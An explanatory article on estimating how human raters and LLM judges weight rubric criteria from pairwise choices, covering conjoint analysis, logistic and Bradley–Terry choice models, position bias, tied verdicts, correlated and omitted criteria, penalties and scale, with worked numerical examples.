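# Estimating how people and language-model judges weight rubric criteria from pairwise choices

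## Rubric criteria, pairwise choices and preference weights

A preference weight measures how much one quality of an answer, such as its correctness, clarity, length or tone, counts when someone picks the better of two answers. Researchers estimate these weights by recording which answer in each of many pairs does better on each quality, then fitting a regression that predicts the picks from those records. The chooser can be a person or an LLM judge, which is a large language model used to choose between answers or grade them. Developers use LLM judges where human evaluation is impractical, so it matters to them whether the judges reward the same qualities that people do. Much of the statistics comes from conjoint analysis, which marketing researchers took up in the 1970s to find out what buyers value in a product.

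Suppose someone asks how to tell whether a year is a leap year. Answer A takes three sentences to explain that the year must be divisible by 4 and that a century year must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. Answer B is one line and gives only the divisible-by-4 rule. Answer A is more correct, but Answer B is shorter and gives the right result for every year from 1901 to 2099. A person picks B, and an LLM judge picks A.

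The person's choice has several possible explanations. The person may know the century rule but think it isn't worth two extra sentences, may not have noticed that B leaves it out, or may have clicked on whichever answer came first. The judge's choice is just as ambiguous, because A is both more correct and longer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of LLM judges, defines verbosity bias as a judge's tendency to favour longer answers even when they are less clear or less accurate. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that this tendency differs between model families, so nobody can assume a particular judge has it without testing that judge.

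The leap-year pair is invented, but similar disagreements occur in practice. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who chose a code completion that wrote out its starting case, while five of the eight judges with stable verdicts chose a more minimal version.

### Why the agreement rate is not enough

Researchers usually grade a judge by its agreement rate, the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer as a person. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on chat answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as human annotators agreed with one another, and this figure became a common reference point. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites it as support for using judges as a screening tool in some settings, but warns that it does not establish their reliability in every domain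 or under every rubric.

An agreement rate records the leap-year pair only as one miss. Judges that behave quite differently can also have the same agreement rate. For example, suppose a person always picks the more correct of two answers, and in 80 of 100 pairs that answer is also the shorter one. A judge that ignores correctness and always picks the shorter answer will agree with this person on 80 pairs. A judge that follows correctness but errs at random on one pair in five will also agree on about 80. On the 20 pairs where the more correct answer is longer, the brevity judge is wrong every time and the other judge is wrong about four times. The brevity judge's agreement will therefore fall sharply on a new set of questions where the shorter answer is wrong more often.

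*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) compares expert programmers with language models and reports that a model can reproduce the overall distribution of human opinion without capturing what drives people's decisions in specific cases. A model that consistently leans in one direction can even match the human median by accident.

Preference weights are meant to measure what the agreement rate leaves out, and defining them requires a few more terms. A criterion is one named quality on which a study compares two answers, such as correctness or brevity. A rubric is a list of criteria, which papers also call rubric items, attributes or properties. The criterion score is +1 if answer A does better on that criterion, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if neither does. In the leap-year pair, correctness scores +1, brevity −1 and politeness 0. The verdict is the overall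 choice between the two answers, and the rater is the person or judge who makes it.

The criterion scores can come from the rater or from a separate scorer, and this choice determines what a weight can mean. Mittal and colleagues had one model, GPT-5.1, score every pair, then used those scores to explain the verdicts of developers and of 13 judges. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had each of 21 judges score the answers itself, on 87 criteria.

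The preference weight of a criterion is then the regression coefficient that measures how much an advantage on that criterion shifts the log-odds that the rater picks an answer, with the other criteria held equal. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the rater picks the answer and the chance that the rater does not. A rater with a large weight on correctness and a small one on brevity will usually pick the longer leap-year answer.

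### Conjoint analysis

The practice of inferring the value of parts from choices between wholes is decades older than language models. It began as a problem in measurement theory, as the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce recounted in a later review, *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory* (1996). Physics gets many of its basic scales by combining objects. Two rods laid end to end have a length equal to the sum of their lengths, and two objects on one pan of a balance have the sum of their masses. The behavioural sciences have few such operations. For example, there is no way to join a liking for accuracy to a liking for brevity and measure the total directly.

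In the 1960s Gérard Debreu, and then Luce with John Tukey in a paper of 1964, took another route. They started from things that vary in two respects at once and assumed only that someone can put the combinations in order. Let (a, p) stand for an answer with correctness level a and brevity level p. The question is when there exist two scales, φ for correctness and ψ for brevity, such that the rater ranks (a, p) at least as high as (b, q) exactly when

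φ(a) + ψ(p) ≥ φ(b) + ψ(q).

Some of the conditions are what one would expect. The ordering has to be complete and transitive, both components have to matter, and the ranking of two correctness levels must not flip when the brevity level changes. The crucial one is less obvious. It goes by the name of the Thomsen condition: if (a, x) ties with (f, q), and (f, p) ties with (b, x), then (a, p) must tie with (b, q). To see why additive scales require it, write the two ties as equations:

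φ(a) + ψ(x) = φ(f) + ψ(q)

φ(f) + ψ(p) = φ(b) + ψ(x)

Adding the two equations cancels φ(f) and ψ(x), which appear on both sides, and leaves φ(a) + ψ(p) = φ(b) + ψ(q), which is the third tie. If a rater's ties break this rule, no pair of additive scales can represent that rater's ordering. If the rule and the other conditions hold, and the levels are fine enough that one can always find a match, the scales exist. They are derived from the ordering alone, and they give a rate of exchange between the criteria, in which a given step up in correctness offsets a given step down in brevity.

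The axioms describe a rater who never makes a mistake, and Luce listed the treatment of error among the matters that measurement theory had not settled. Applied researchers went ahead without a settled treatment of error. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the approach to marketing in 1971, and Green (1986) recalled their work in *This Week's Citation Classic* as a first attempt to explore its potential for measuring preferences there. A respondent judges whole products that differ in several features at once, and the analyst infers how much the respondent values each feature. The method was attractive partly because a company could save money by describing a car or a hotel on paper instead of building a prototype. By 1986, businesses, government and nonprofit bodies had used it hundreds of times.

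Green and Rao came to conjoint analysis from multidimensional scaling, which marketers used to map how consumers perceive products. They saw conjoint analysis as a complement, a tool for studying the trade-offs that a map of perceptions does not show. The same distinction between detecting a difference and giving it weight applies to LLM judges.

Political scientists adopted the method later and changed its design. *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which 503 online respondents each saw 15 tables, each comparing two hypothetical Democratic candidates for the 2020 US presidential election, and chose the candidate they preferred. The candidates varied in ten attributes, including age, former occupation, military service and position on climate policy. A computer drew the value of each attribute at random and independently of the others,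 so candidates who had served in the military were, apart from chance, no older or more liberal than those who had not. If respondents chose veterans more often, the reason was therefore military service itself rather than another attribute that usually accompanies it.

Here, a conjoint experiment is a choice experiment in which the researcher varies the attributes of the options independently and at random. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, showed that this design lets researchers estimate the causal effects of several attributes simultaneously. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define as the average change in the probability that a respondent chooses a profile when one attribute changes. Bansak and colleagues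 note that conjoint studies in marketing often use a fixed plan of combinations rather than random assignment. The researcher still decides which combinations the respondent will see.

### What "conjoint-style" means for LLM judges

Researchers can run conjoint experiments on AI answers. The documentation of the annotation tool Potato (under *Discrete Choice / Conjoint Analysis*) gives a ready-made task in which annotators choose between AI assistants that differ in response length, tone, whether they use examples and whether they cite sources. Three lengths, three tones and two yes-or-no attributes make 36 possible assistants. A language model can also be the respondent. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models chose among five hotels with different ratings, review counts and prices.

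Most studies of LLM judges are recorded-choice studies. They take answers as a model wrote them, collect verdicts from people or judges, then score the answers on each criterion and regress the verdicts on those scores. The pairs of Mittal and colleagues came from developers' use of coding assistants and a public chat site, and those of Cao and colleagues came from 17 public data sources. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) likewise regresses human and LLM preferences on features of the answers, but uses a neural network to extract the features from the data. "Conjoint-style" is a fair label for this work as long as readers remember that it breaks a choice into weighted parts, as conjoint analysis does, but does not assign those parts at random.

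The loss matters because qualities of natural text are often correlated. Answers with a worked example, for instance, tend to be longer. Suppose raters like worked examples and are indifferent to length, but the list of criteria includes length and not examples. The regression will then give length a positive weight, since longer answers won more often. Adding a criterion for worked examples would help, provided the scorer can recognise them, but no list covers everything a reader may respond to. And if two listed criteria almost always vary together, as correctness and length might in a set of answers like the leap-year ones, the regression can barely separate their weights. An experimenter could separate length from worked examples by writing long answers without examples and short answers with them, but someone using a log of old choices needs the log to contain enough of both.

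A weight from a recorded-choice study is therefore an association. Among answers like those studied, the rater tends to prefer answers with this advantage, after allowing for the other criteria on the list. That can be enough to predict verdicts, but it is weaker evidence that shortening an answer would make the rater prefer it.

Recorded choices have the advantage that the rater responds to actual text. In a task like Potato's, a card states that the tone is formal, so the respondent does not have to detect formality in a paragraph.

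### Noticing, weighing and choosing consistently

A person and a language-model judge can disagree because they notice different things in the answers, give different weight to each quality, or differ in how consistently they choose. A single verdict combines the effects of all three. Much of the difficulty in reading the literature comes from papers that report weights without stating that these also combine all three.

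Cao and colleagues distinguish noticing a quality in an answer, which they call perception, from weighing it, which they call prioritization. In their example, 19 judges compared two answers about home workouts, and 8 chose one while 11 chose the other. All 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 who gave a stable judgement about insight found answer A more insightful. So the split did not arise because some judges missed either difference. Some judges may have given specificity more weight than others did, but a difference over another criterion or plain inconsistency could also have produced the split. The method needs many pairs because one pair cannot show which explanation is correct.

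When a separate scorer rates the criteria, it is harder to tell whether a person missed a difference or noticed it and gave it little weight. The person who picked the one-line leap-year answer, for example, may never have heard of the century rule. The scorer, who knows the rule, enters +1 for correctness, and the person's choice goes against that score. Over many such pairs, the fitted weight on correctness falls, just as it would for someone who knew the rule and did not care. The first reader needs the missing fact, while the second has a preference that a judge perhaps ought to copy. Even when raters score the criteria themselves, the weights only summarize their behaviour. Cao and colleagues say that their weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation.

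The overall size of a rater's coefficients, called the rater's scale, reflects how consistently the rater chooses. If one rater has weights of 2 on correctness and 1 on brevity, and another has 1 and 0.5, both trade correctness against brevity at the same rate, but the second chooses less predictably. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* gives scale as its reason for not comparing raw coefficients across models or across temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is).

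Position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the pair, is a more systematic kind of inconsistency. The 2023 study tested for it by calling GPT-3.5 twice on the same question to get two similar answers, then asking judges to choose between them. Because the answers were so similar, a consistent preference for one position had to come from the position itself. Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all showed strong position bias, and most of them favoured whichever answer came first. Those models are long out of date, but many later studies guard against the same problem by presenting each pair in both orders and checking whether the judge chooses the same answer or the same position each time.

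## How weights are estimated from choices

Researchers usually estimate preference weights with a logistic choice model, in which the log-odds of choosing answer A is a weighted sum of its criterion scores against answer B. The formula follows from a simple account of how a rater chooses. Each answer has a utility, a number for how much the rater likes it, and the rater picks the answer with the higher utility. Part of the utility comes from the criteria, and the rest is noise:

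U_A = Σ w_i x_iA + ε_A

U_B = Σ w_i x_iB + ε_B

Here x_iA is the level of answer A on criterion i, w_i is the preference weight of that criterion, and Σ sums over all the criteria. The noise term ε covers everything else that affects the choice, such as a lapse of attention or a quality missing from the list.

The rater picks A when U_A exceeds U_B. Collecting the criteria on one side and the noise on the other turns this condition into

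Σ w_i (x_iA − x_iB) > ε_B − ε_A

so the choice depends only on differences between the answers. Call the difference on each criterion d_i. Anything that raises both utilities by the same amount, such as an interesting topic, drops out.

Turning this inequality into a probability requires an assumption about the noise, and the standard one is that ε_A and ε_B are independent draws from the same Gumbel (extreme-value) distribution. Lurkin, in *Binary choice*, justifies this by treating each noise term as the largest of many unobserved influences, such as the rater's mood or experience, because the maximum of many independent random variables approximately follows that distribution. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, and the chance that it falls below a number t is σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The chance that the rater picks A is therefore σ(Σ w_i d_i).

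One term is still missing. If the rater leans towards whichever answer comes first, the noise has a higher average for that answer. Lurkin shows that the gap between the two averages can move out of the noise and become a constant, b, which gives the full model:

P(A chosen) = σ(b + Σ w_i d_i)

Analysts cannot estimate the size of the noise from choices, because doubling every utility, noise included, leaves every choice the same. They instead fix it by convention, so that ε_B − ε_A has a standard deviation of about 1.8. A weight of 1.0 is then a little over half a standard deviation of noise. With the noise fixed, noisier choices reduce the scale of the estimated weights.

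Fitting the model means finding the values of b and the weights that make the recorded verdicts most probable. With a single criterion and no constant, the weight can be calculated directly. If two answers differ in correctness in 200 pairs and the more correct one wins 146 of them, the weight is the log-odds of winning, ln(146/54), or about 1.0. With many criteria, a computer has to search for the weights, but the search is easy. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that the log-likelihood of a logit model is strictly concave, so it has a single peak, which any sound program will find.

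McFadden's survey also shows that any cumulative distribution function, not just the logistic, can turn weighted differences into probabilities. The normal distribution gives the probit model, which economists also use. It is harder to check whether the two noise terms are independent, because only their difference affects a choice between two answers. Pairwise choices therefore look the same whether the terms are correlated or simply smaller. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices are insufficient for learning such correlations and that choices of the best of three answers can reveal them. Assuming independence matters little if the goal is only to explain verdicts on pairs.

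### Bradley–Terry and McFadden's choice model

Most chatbot leaderboards use an older, related model called the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives every option a single strength, θ, and sets the chance that option i beats option j to σ(θ_i − θ_j). In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted it to 2,038 votes in which 779 users compared data analyses by 12 language models. The 12 resulting strengths rank the models by their tendency to win but don't explain why users preferred some analyses to others.

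The logistic choice model replaces each answer's strength with a weighted sum of its qualities, so researchers can learn from answers that appear only once. Most answers in a recorded-choice study belong to a single pair, and one win or loss gives almost no information about an answer's strength. But answers may differ in correctness in hundreds of pairs, and each of those pairs helps to estimate the same weight.

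The weighted model makes a stronger assumption than the Bradley–Terry model, because it requires the same trade-off between criteria in every pair. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* by fitting both models to the same choices. They asked language models in the roles of patient, physician and operations staff to choose between 11 ways of running an emergency department, each with its own average waiting time and weekly opening hours for a minor injuries unit. Their Bradley–Terry model gives each of the 11 configurations its own score, which can reflect any reason for choosing it. Their weighted model has only two weights, one for waiting time and one for opening hours. If the Bradley–Terry model predicted new choices much better, the two weights would be missing something that affected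 the choices.

The economist Daniel McFadden derived the weighted version in a 1974 paper that later contributed to a Nobel Prize. In Access Magazine, McFadden recalled drawing on the psychologists Thurstone and Luce and the economist Marschak, then applying the method to travel in Pittsburgh, including choices of destination and means of transport. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) account, Thurstone and Luce treated individual choice as inherently random, while McFadden assumed that each person chooses deterministically and that the randomness in the formula reflects what the analyst does not know about the person and the options.

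McFadden's interpretation of the noise term suits LLM judges well. Even if a judge gives the same verdict every time it sees a pair, the regression still needs a noise term, because the criteria never capture everything in the text that affects the verdict. If all the weights are small, the judge may therefore be erratic, or it may consistently follow something the criteria leave out.

### Reading a weight

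Suppose a regression on one person's verdicts gives weights of 1.0 for correctness, 0.4 for clarity and 0.5 for brevity, with no position effect. The table shows each weight as an odds ratio and as a probability. The odds ratio, e^w, is the factor by which an advantage on the criterion multiplies the odds of being chosen. The probability, σ(w), is the chance that an answer wins when it is better on that criterion and equal on the others.

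| Criterion | Weight | Odds ratio | Chance of winning on this criterion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| Brevity | 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% |
| Clarity | 0.4 | 1.49 | 59.9% |

Now let answer A be more correct, while answer B is both clearer and briefer. The scores are +1, −1 and −1, and the sum is

1.0 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1

which gives A a chance of σ(0.1), or 52.5%. Correctness is this person's most important criterion by a wide margin, yet two smaller advantages together almost cancel it. If the answers were equally clear, the sum would be 0.5 and A would win 62.2% of the time.

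Papers report weights in different forms. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability σ(w) and calls it the degree of preference. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) subtracts one half from this probability, so the correctness weight above would appear as 0.23. Sun and colleagues report odds ratios. An odds ratio of R corresponds to a probability of R/(1 + R).

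The probability is the easiest to misread, because the effect of correctness on it depends on the answer's other advantages. If the two answers are otherwise level, being more correct raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 73.1%. If its other advantages already add 2 to the log-odds, the chance rises only from 88.1% to 95.3%. The odds ratio is 2.72 in both cases. Another mistake is to count the step from worse to better as one unit. An answer that was less correct than its rival and becomes more correct moves from −1 to +1, which raises the log-odds by 2.0 and multiplies the odds by 7.4.

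### Scoring the differences

The derivation doesn't specify how to measure d_i. Li and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo rate each answer from 0 to 3 on most of their 29 properties, then kept only the direction of the difference (+1, 0 or −1). Every weight then has the same unit, an advantage of any size. But a trivial slip and a dangerous error can both produce a difference of +1, so the weight on correctness is an average over the mix of errors in the dataset.

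Three-level scores also depart slightly from the utility interpretation. Suppose answer A is more correct than B, and B is more correct than C. All three pairs then get a score of +1 in favor of the more correct answer. No set of levels x could produce these scores, because the gap between A and C would have to be the sum of the other two gaps, +2. The model is still a reasonable regression for pairs, but its weights no longer come from a utility that each answer keeps across comparisons.

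Numerical differences keep more information. In *PReMISE* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V3 scores both answers from 0 to 10 on each rubric item, and the regression uses the difference between the two scores. Sun and colleagues measured nine quantities, including run time, word count and number of figures. They took logarithms before subtracting because these quantities have a long upper tail, then divided each difference by its standard deviation. Their odds ratio of 1.59 for run time means that an increase of one standard deviation in this difference goes with 59% higher odds of winning. But the size of a standard deviation depends on the dataset. If the same users compared analyses that all took about the same time, one standard deviation would be a difference of seconds, and the odds ratio would be close to 1 even if the users valued the same things as before.

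### Position and tied verdicts

The constant b accounts for position bias. With the weights above and b = 0.3 in favour of whichever answer comes first, the more correct answer has a sum of 0.4 and wins 59.9% of the time when it is first, but has a sum of −0.2 and wins 45.0% of the time when it is second. Swapping the order therefore changes which answer is more likely to win. Boresta and colleagues included such a term and found that their models' choices depended largely on presentation order. Waiting times and opening hours improved predictions beyond presentation order in only two of six combinations of model and role.

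Li and colleagues instead left the constant out of the regression. They showed each language model every pair in both orders and averaged each answer's log-probability across the two, which removes most of the position effect before the regression. The constant should also be left out when a dataset lists the winning answer first in every row, because a constant would then fit every verdict by position alone.

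The model has only two outcomes, so it does not fit tied verdicts, which are common. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that users declared a draw in roughly 30–40% of votes in three public datasets. A tie on a single criterion is harmless, because the score is 0 and the pair adds nothing to that weight.

One common shortcut counts a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls every weight towards zero. If the more correct answer wins 73.1% of decided votes and 35% of all votes are ties, its overall score is about 65%, and a weight of 1.0 becomes 0.62. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) argues that it is more natural to model a tie as a separate outcome. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two such models. S denotes the sum b + Σ w_i d_i.

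- In the model of Rao and Kupper, the rater declares a tie unless one utility exceeds the other by more than a threshold η. The chance of choosing A is σ(S − η), the chance of choosing B is σ(−S − η), and the remainder is the chance of a tie.
- In Davidson's model, the chances of A, B and a tie are in the proportions e^(S/2), e^(−S/2) and ν, where a larger ν means more ties.

Li and colleagues dropped the tied votes, which is the simplest method. Whether that distorts the weights depends on how ties arise. Under Davidson's model, the odds of A against B among the decided votes are still e^S, so those votes give the right weights. Dropping ties exaggerates the weights under Rao and Kupper's model. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a true S of 1.0 is estimated as 1.23.

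Both models make ties more likely as the two options get closer in strength, but Tang and colleagues found that the gap between two chatbots' overall ratings hardly predicted ties. This is weak evidence about close pairs of answers, because two chatbots with equal ratings can still write very different answers to a given question. The same study found that ties were 37% more likely on the questions that GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. Dropping ties therefore leaves a larger share of votes from harder and more subjective questions, where the weight on correctness may differ.

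### When one weight is not enough

A weighted sum implies that brevity is worth the same in every pair, which is often false. For example, the best level of conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*). Researchers can handle this by multiplying the brevity score by an indicator for task type, so that each type gets its own weight, or by running a separate regression for each type. Li and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of their scenarios, such as code or creative writing.

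Some criteria interact. For example, a reader may care about brevity only when neither answer is more correct. A model can represent this with a term that multiplies the brevity score by the absolute value of the correctness score. A coefficient of −0.3 on that term would cut the brevity weight from 0.5 to 0.2 in pairs where one answer is more correct. The absolute value is needed because swapping the labels A and B reverses both scores, which leaves their plain product unchanged. A term using the plain product would therefore favour the same position whichever answer was there, like a position bias that applies only in some pairs.

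Sometimes a model of choices leaves out the quantity people judge by. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied people who compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Earlier work had put the total reward earned in each stretch into the logistic function. In one of their illustrations, a car speeding towards a wall has not yet incurred a penalty, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape and a small penalty. Total reward favours the first car, though most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues replaced total reward with a measure of how far each stretch fell short of the best available decisions, and the same logistic function then predicted real choices better. A rubric regression can fail in the same way if readers judge something that no weighted sum of its items expresses.

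A model with more terms needs more data. Ten criteria form 45 pairs, so a study that estimates an interaction for each pair may have too few verdicts to estimate even the main weights well.

### How precise the estimates are

A rough calculation shows what to expect. Take 500 pairs, of which 200 differ on a given criterion. The other 300 have a score of 0 and add no direct information about its weight. In a logistic model, each pair with a score of +1 or −1 contributes p(1 − p) units of information, where p is the chance that A wins. When the weights are near zero, p is about one half and each pair contributes 0.25. The 200 pairs contribute 50, and the standard error is

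1/√50 ≈ 0.14

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the estimate for brevity is 0.5, the interval runs from roughly 0.22 to 0.78, or from 55% to 69% in probabilities. That is enough to show that the person prefers shorter answers, but not that brevity matters more than clarity, whose weight is 0.4, because the difference between the two weights has a standard error of 0.2 even with uncorrelated scores. Pairs in which one answer is the clear favorite provide less information about the weights. When the better answer wins 73% of the time, p(1 − p) falls to about 0.20 and the standard error rises to 0.16.

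Precision improves slowly as pairs are added. To reach a standard error of 0.05, a study needs 1,600 pairs that differ on the criterion, which means 4,000 pairs in all if 40% differ. Splitting 500 pairs evenly among five types of task leaves about 40 differing pairs in each and a standard error of 0.32.

Many studies estimate these errors with a bootstrap. The computer draws a new dataset of the same size from the original pairs, with replacement, refits the model, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting weights forms the interval. Sun and colleagues used 2,000 resamples. Boresta and colleagues used a parametric version, in which the fitted model generates 1,000 sets of artificial choices. They note that the resulting interval assumes the model is correct and does not allow for a trade-off that varies from pair to pair.

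A bootstrap gives reliable intervals only if it resamples the right units. Blumer and colleagues showed each language model 200 pairs in two orders and with 50 wordings of the question, for 20,000 comparisons per model. When they tested win rates, they counted each pair once, because a model that prefers one name to another will tend to do so under most wordings. Treating the 20,000 comparisons as independent could have made the intervals up to ten times too narrow. Sun and colleagues resampled human votes rather than voters, although their users cast 2.6 votes each on average. If a user's votes resemble one another, the resulting intervals are somewhat too narrow.

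### Correlated criteria

This assumes that the criteria vary independently. Suppose clarity and brevity differ in the same 200 pairs, and the clearer answer is also the briefer one in 180 of them. The correlation between the two scores is then 0.8, which raises the standard error of each weight by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or 1.67, from 0.14 to about 0.24. The interval for a brevity weight of 0.5 now runs from 0.04 to 0.96.

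In the 180 pairs where one answer is both clearer and briefer, that answer's advantage is the sum of the two weights. These pairs give a good estimate of the sum, with a standard error of 0.15, but no information about how it divides between clarity and brevity. Only the 20 pairs where the clearer answer is longer can separate the two weights, and they estimate the difference between them with a standard error of 0.45. Chance results in a handful of those 20 pairs can therefore shift much of the weight from one criterion to the other. Without such pairs, the weights could not be separated, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out for perfectly correlated features.

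The data analyses of Sun and colleagues show this effect. When they entered the features into the regression one at a time, controlling for which models wrote the two analyses, all nine were associated with winning. An analysis with one standard deviation more words had 1.28 times the odds of winning, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.52. Longer analyses also tend to have more figures and tables and to take longer to produce. When all nine features entered the regression together, the odds ratio for words fell to 0.81, and its interval ran from 0.52 to 1.26, 2.8 times as wide on the log scale.

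| Feature | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio with all nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Longer run time | 1.83 (1.56–2.17) | 1.59 (1.29–1.99) |
| More figures | 1.51 (1.29–1.83) | 1.68 (1.36–2.14) |
| More model turns | 1.51 (1.31–1.75) | 0.99 (0.67–1.48) |
| More words | 1.28 (1.11–1.52) | 0.81 (0.52–1.26) |

Sun and colleagues conclude that correlated features largely account for the apparent preference for longer prose. The point estimates are consistent with this, but the interval includes both a modest preference for longer prose and a strong dislike of it, so the regression does not show that users are indifferent to length. The result for figures is much firmer because its interval is well above 1 in both models.

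Which column to use depends on the comparison of interest. The odds ratio for words alone describes how longer reports fare, including the effects of whatever usually accompanies length. The joint odds ratio describes how a longer report would fare against one with the same number of pages, figures and tables, which is a less common comparison. A criterion's weight therefore depends on which other criteria are in the regression, so two studies with different rubrics can report different weights for brevity from the same verdicts.

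### Omitted criteria

A criterion that nobody scored can also shift the estimated weights, and in this case the interval doesn't show the problem. Suppose a study scores only brevity for the earlier person, whose weights are 0.5 for brevity and 0.4 for clarity. In 200 pairs that are level on correctness, the briefer answer is also the clearer one in 180. The person chooses it in 71.1% of those and 52.5% of the other 20, or 69.2% overall, so the regression estimates a brevity weight of 0.81. In a second set of 200 pairs, the briefer answer is the clearer one in only 20, and the estimate is 0.17 even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

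More data would make both figures more precise but wouldn't bring either closer to 0.5. If brevity and clarity were unrelated, the distortion would almost disappear. The fitted weight would be 0.48, slightly too small because the effect of clarity would add to the noise.

Something similar happens in models that score job applicants. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers a rubric that omits a quality, such as public service, that matters for the outcome and is more common among women. Scored features that also differ by gender then act as proxies for the missing quality. As a result, the model can treat otherwise similar men and women differently even when its training labels are unbiased.

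The missing variable can lie outside the text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a platform where medical experts and ordinary users write their own questions. Experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like such detail. A regression that omits the voter's expertise will make technical language look appealing to users in general, when it may appeal only to experts. Model identity mattered in a similar way in Sun and colleagues' study. The analysis that used more tokens won 49.7% of the time, which looks like indifference to token count. After the researchers controlled for model strength, one standard deviation more tokens was associated with 1.56 times the odds of winning. The raw win rate probably hid this association because some of the weaker models used more tokens.

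Researchers can add the suspected criterion or a term for the type of user to the statistical model. They can also test a weight on minimal pairs, which are options that differ in only one respect, as Blumer and colleagues did to check their coefficients. Random assignment removes the problem by design.

### Why penalties do not fix this

Many studies add a penalty that discourages large weights. A ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2) Σ w_i² from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to assuming a normal prior centred on zero for each weight. If the politer answer won in all six pairs where politeness differed, the unpenalised weight for politeness would be infinite, and the penalty keeps it finite. Boresta and colleagues used a very light penalty, with λ = 0.01, to avoid such extreme values.

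When criteria are correlated, a ridge penalty tends to spread weight across them. Suppose a rater with a weight of 0.5 on brevity and 0 on clarity judges the 200 pairs in which the two criteria agree 180 times. With λ = 10, the penalty keeps about 90% of the sum of the weights, which the data measure well, but only about 50% of their difference. The average estimates are roughly 0.35 for brevity and 0.10 for clarity. They vary less from sample to sample than unpenalised estimates would, but they wrongly give clarity a positive weight.

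Li and colleagues used a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and so favours small weights. With their setting of 0.1, 95% of the prior probability lies between −0.3 and 0.3, where an advantage on one property gives at most a 57% chance of winning. The prior moves a clearly non-zero weight towards zero by about 0.2 in a dataset with 200 informative pairs, but by only 0.05 with 800. A property that seldom differs within a pair can therefore look less important than one that often does, even if the rater cares about both equally. When two properties are correlated, a Laplace prior also tends to concentrate the weight on whichever fits slightly better in the sample, which may be the wrong one.

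*PReMISE* selects the strength of its ridge penalty by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking predictions on the rest. This is a sensible way to predict verdicts, but it does not settle how to divide the weight between overlapping criteria. If clarity and brevity agree in 90% of the pairs, very different divisions of the weight between them will predict almost equally well. *PReMISE* also reports how evenly the weights are spread over the rubric, as a sign of how many items carry information. A ridge penalty makes that spread look more even when items overlap.

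A penalty only affects the weights of listed criteria, so it cannot recover a missing one. For correlated criteria, the better remedy is a different set of pairs. In the example with clarity and brevity, another 200 pairs from the same source would lower the standard error of each weight from 0.24 to 0.17, while another 200 pairs in which the clearer answer is the longer one would lower it to 0.10.

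## When the weights of people and judges can be compared

In the running example, one person's weights are 1.0 for correctness, 0.4 for clarity and 0.5 for brevity. Suppose an LLM judge chooses between the same pairs, and the same regression estimates its weights as 2.0, 0.8 and −0.3.

| Criterion | Person | Judge | Judge minus person | Judge, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
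| Clarity | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Brevity | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.15 |

Correctness counts 2.5 times as much as clarity for both the person and the judge. The judge's weights on these two criteria are twice the person's, which could mean that it has the same priorities but chooses more consistently. If so, halving the judge's weights puts both raters on the same scale, and they differ only on brevity, where the person prefers shorter answers and the judge slightly prefers longer ones. Subtracting the weights without halving the judge's first would make the judge appear to overweight correctness and clarity as well as underweight brevity.

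### Scale

Because the regression fixes the size of the noise by convention, a weight measures utility relative to noise. If an advantage on criterion i adds α_i to the utility, and the noise is s times its conventional size, the fitted weight is

w_i = α_i / s

In *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, Swait and Louviere (1993) warned marketing researchers that two data sets with the same preferences will give different coefficients if their error variances differ. They proposed a test that separates a difference in scale from a difference in the parameters themselves.

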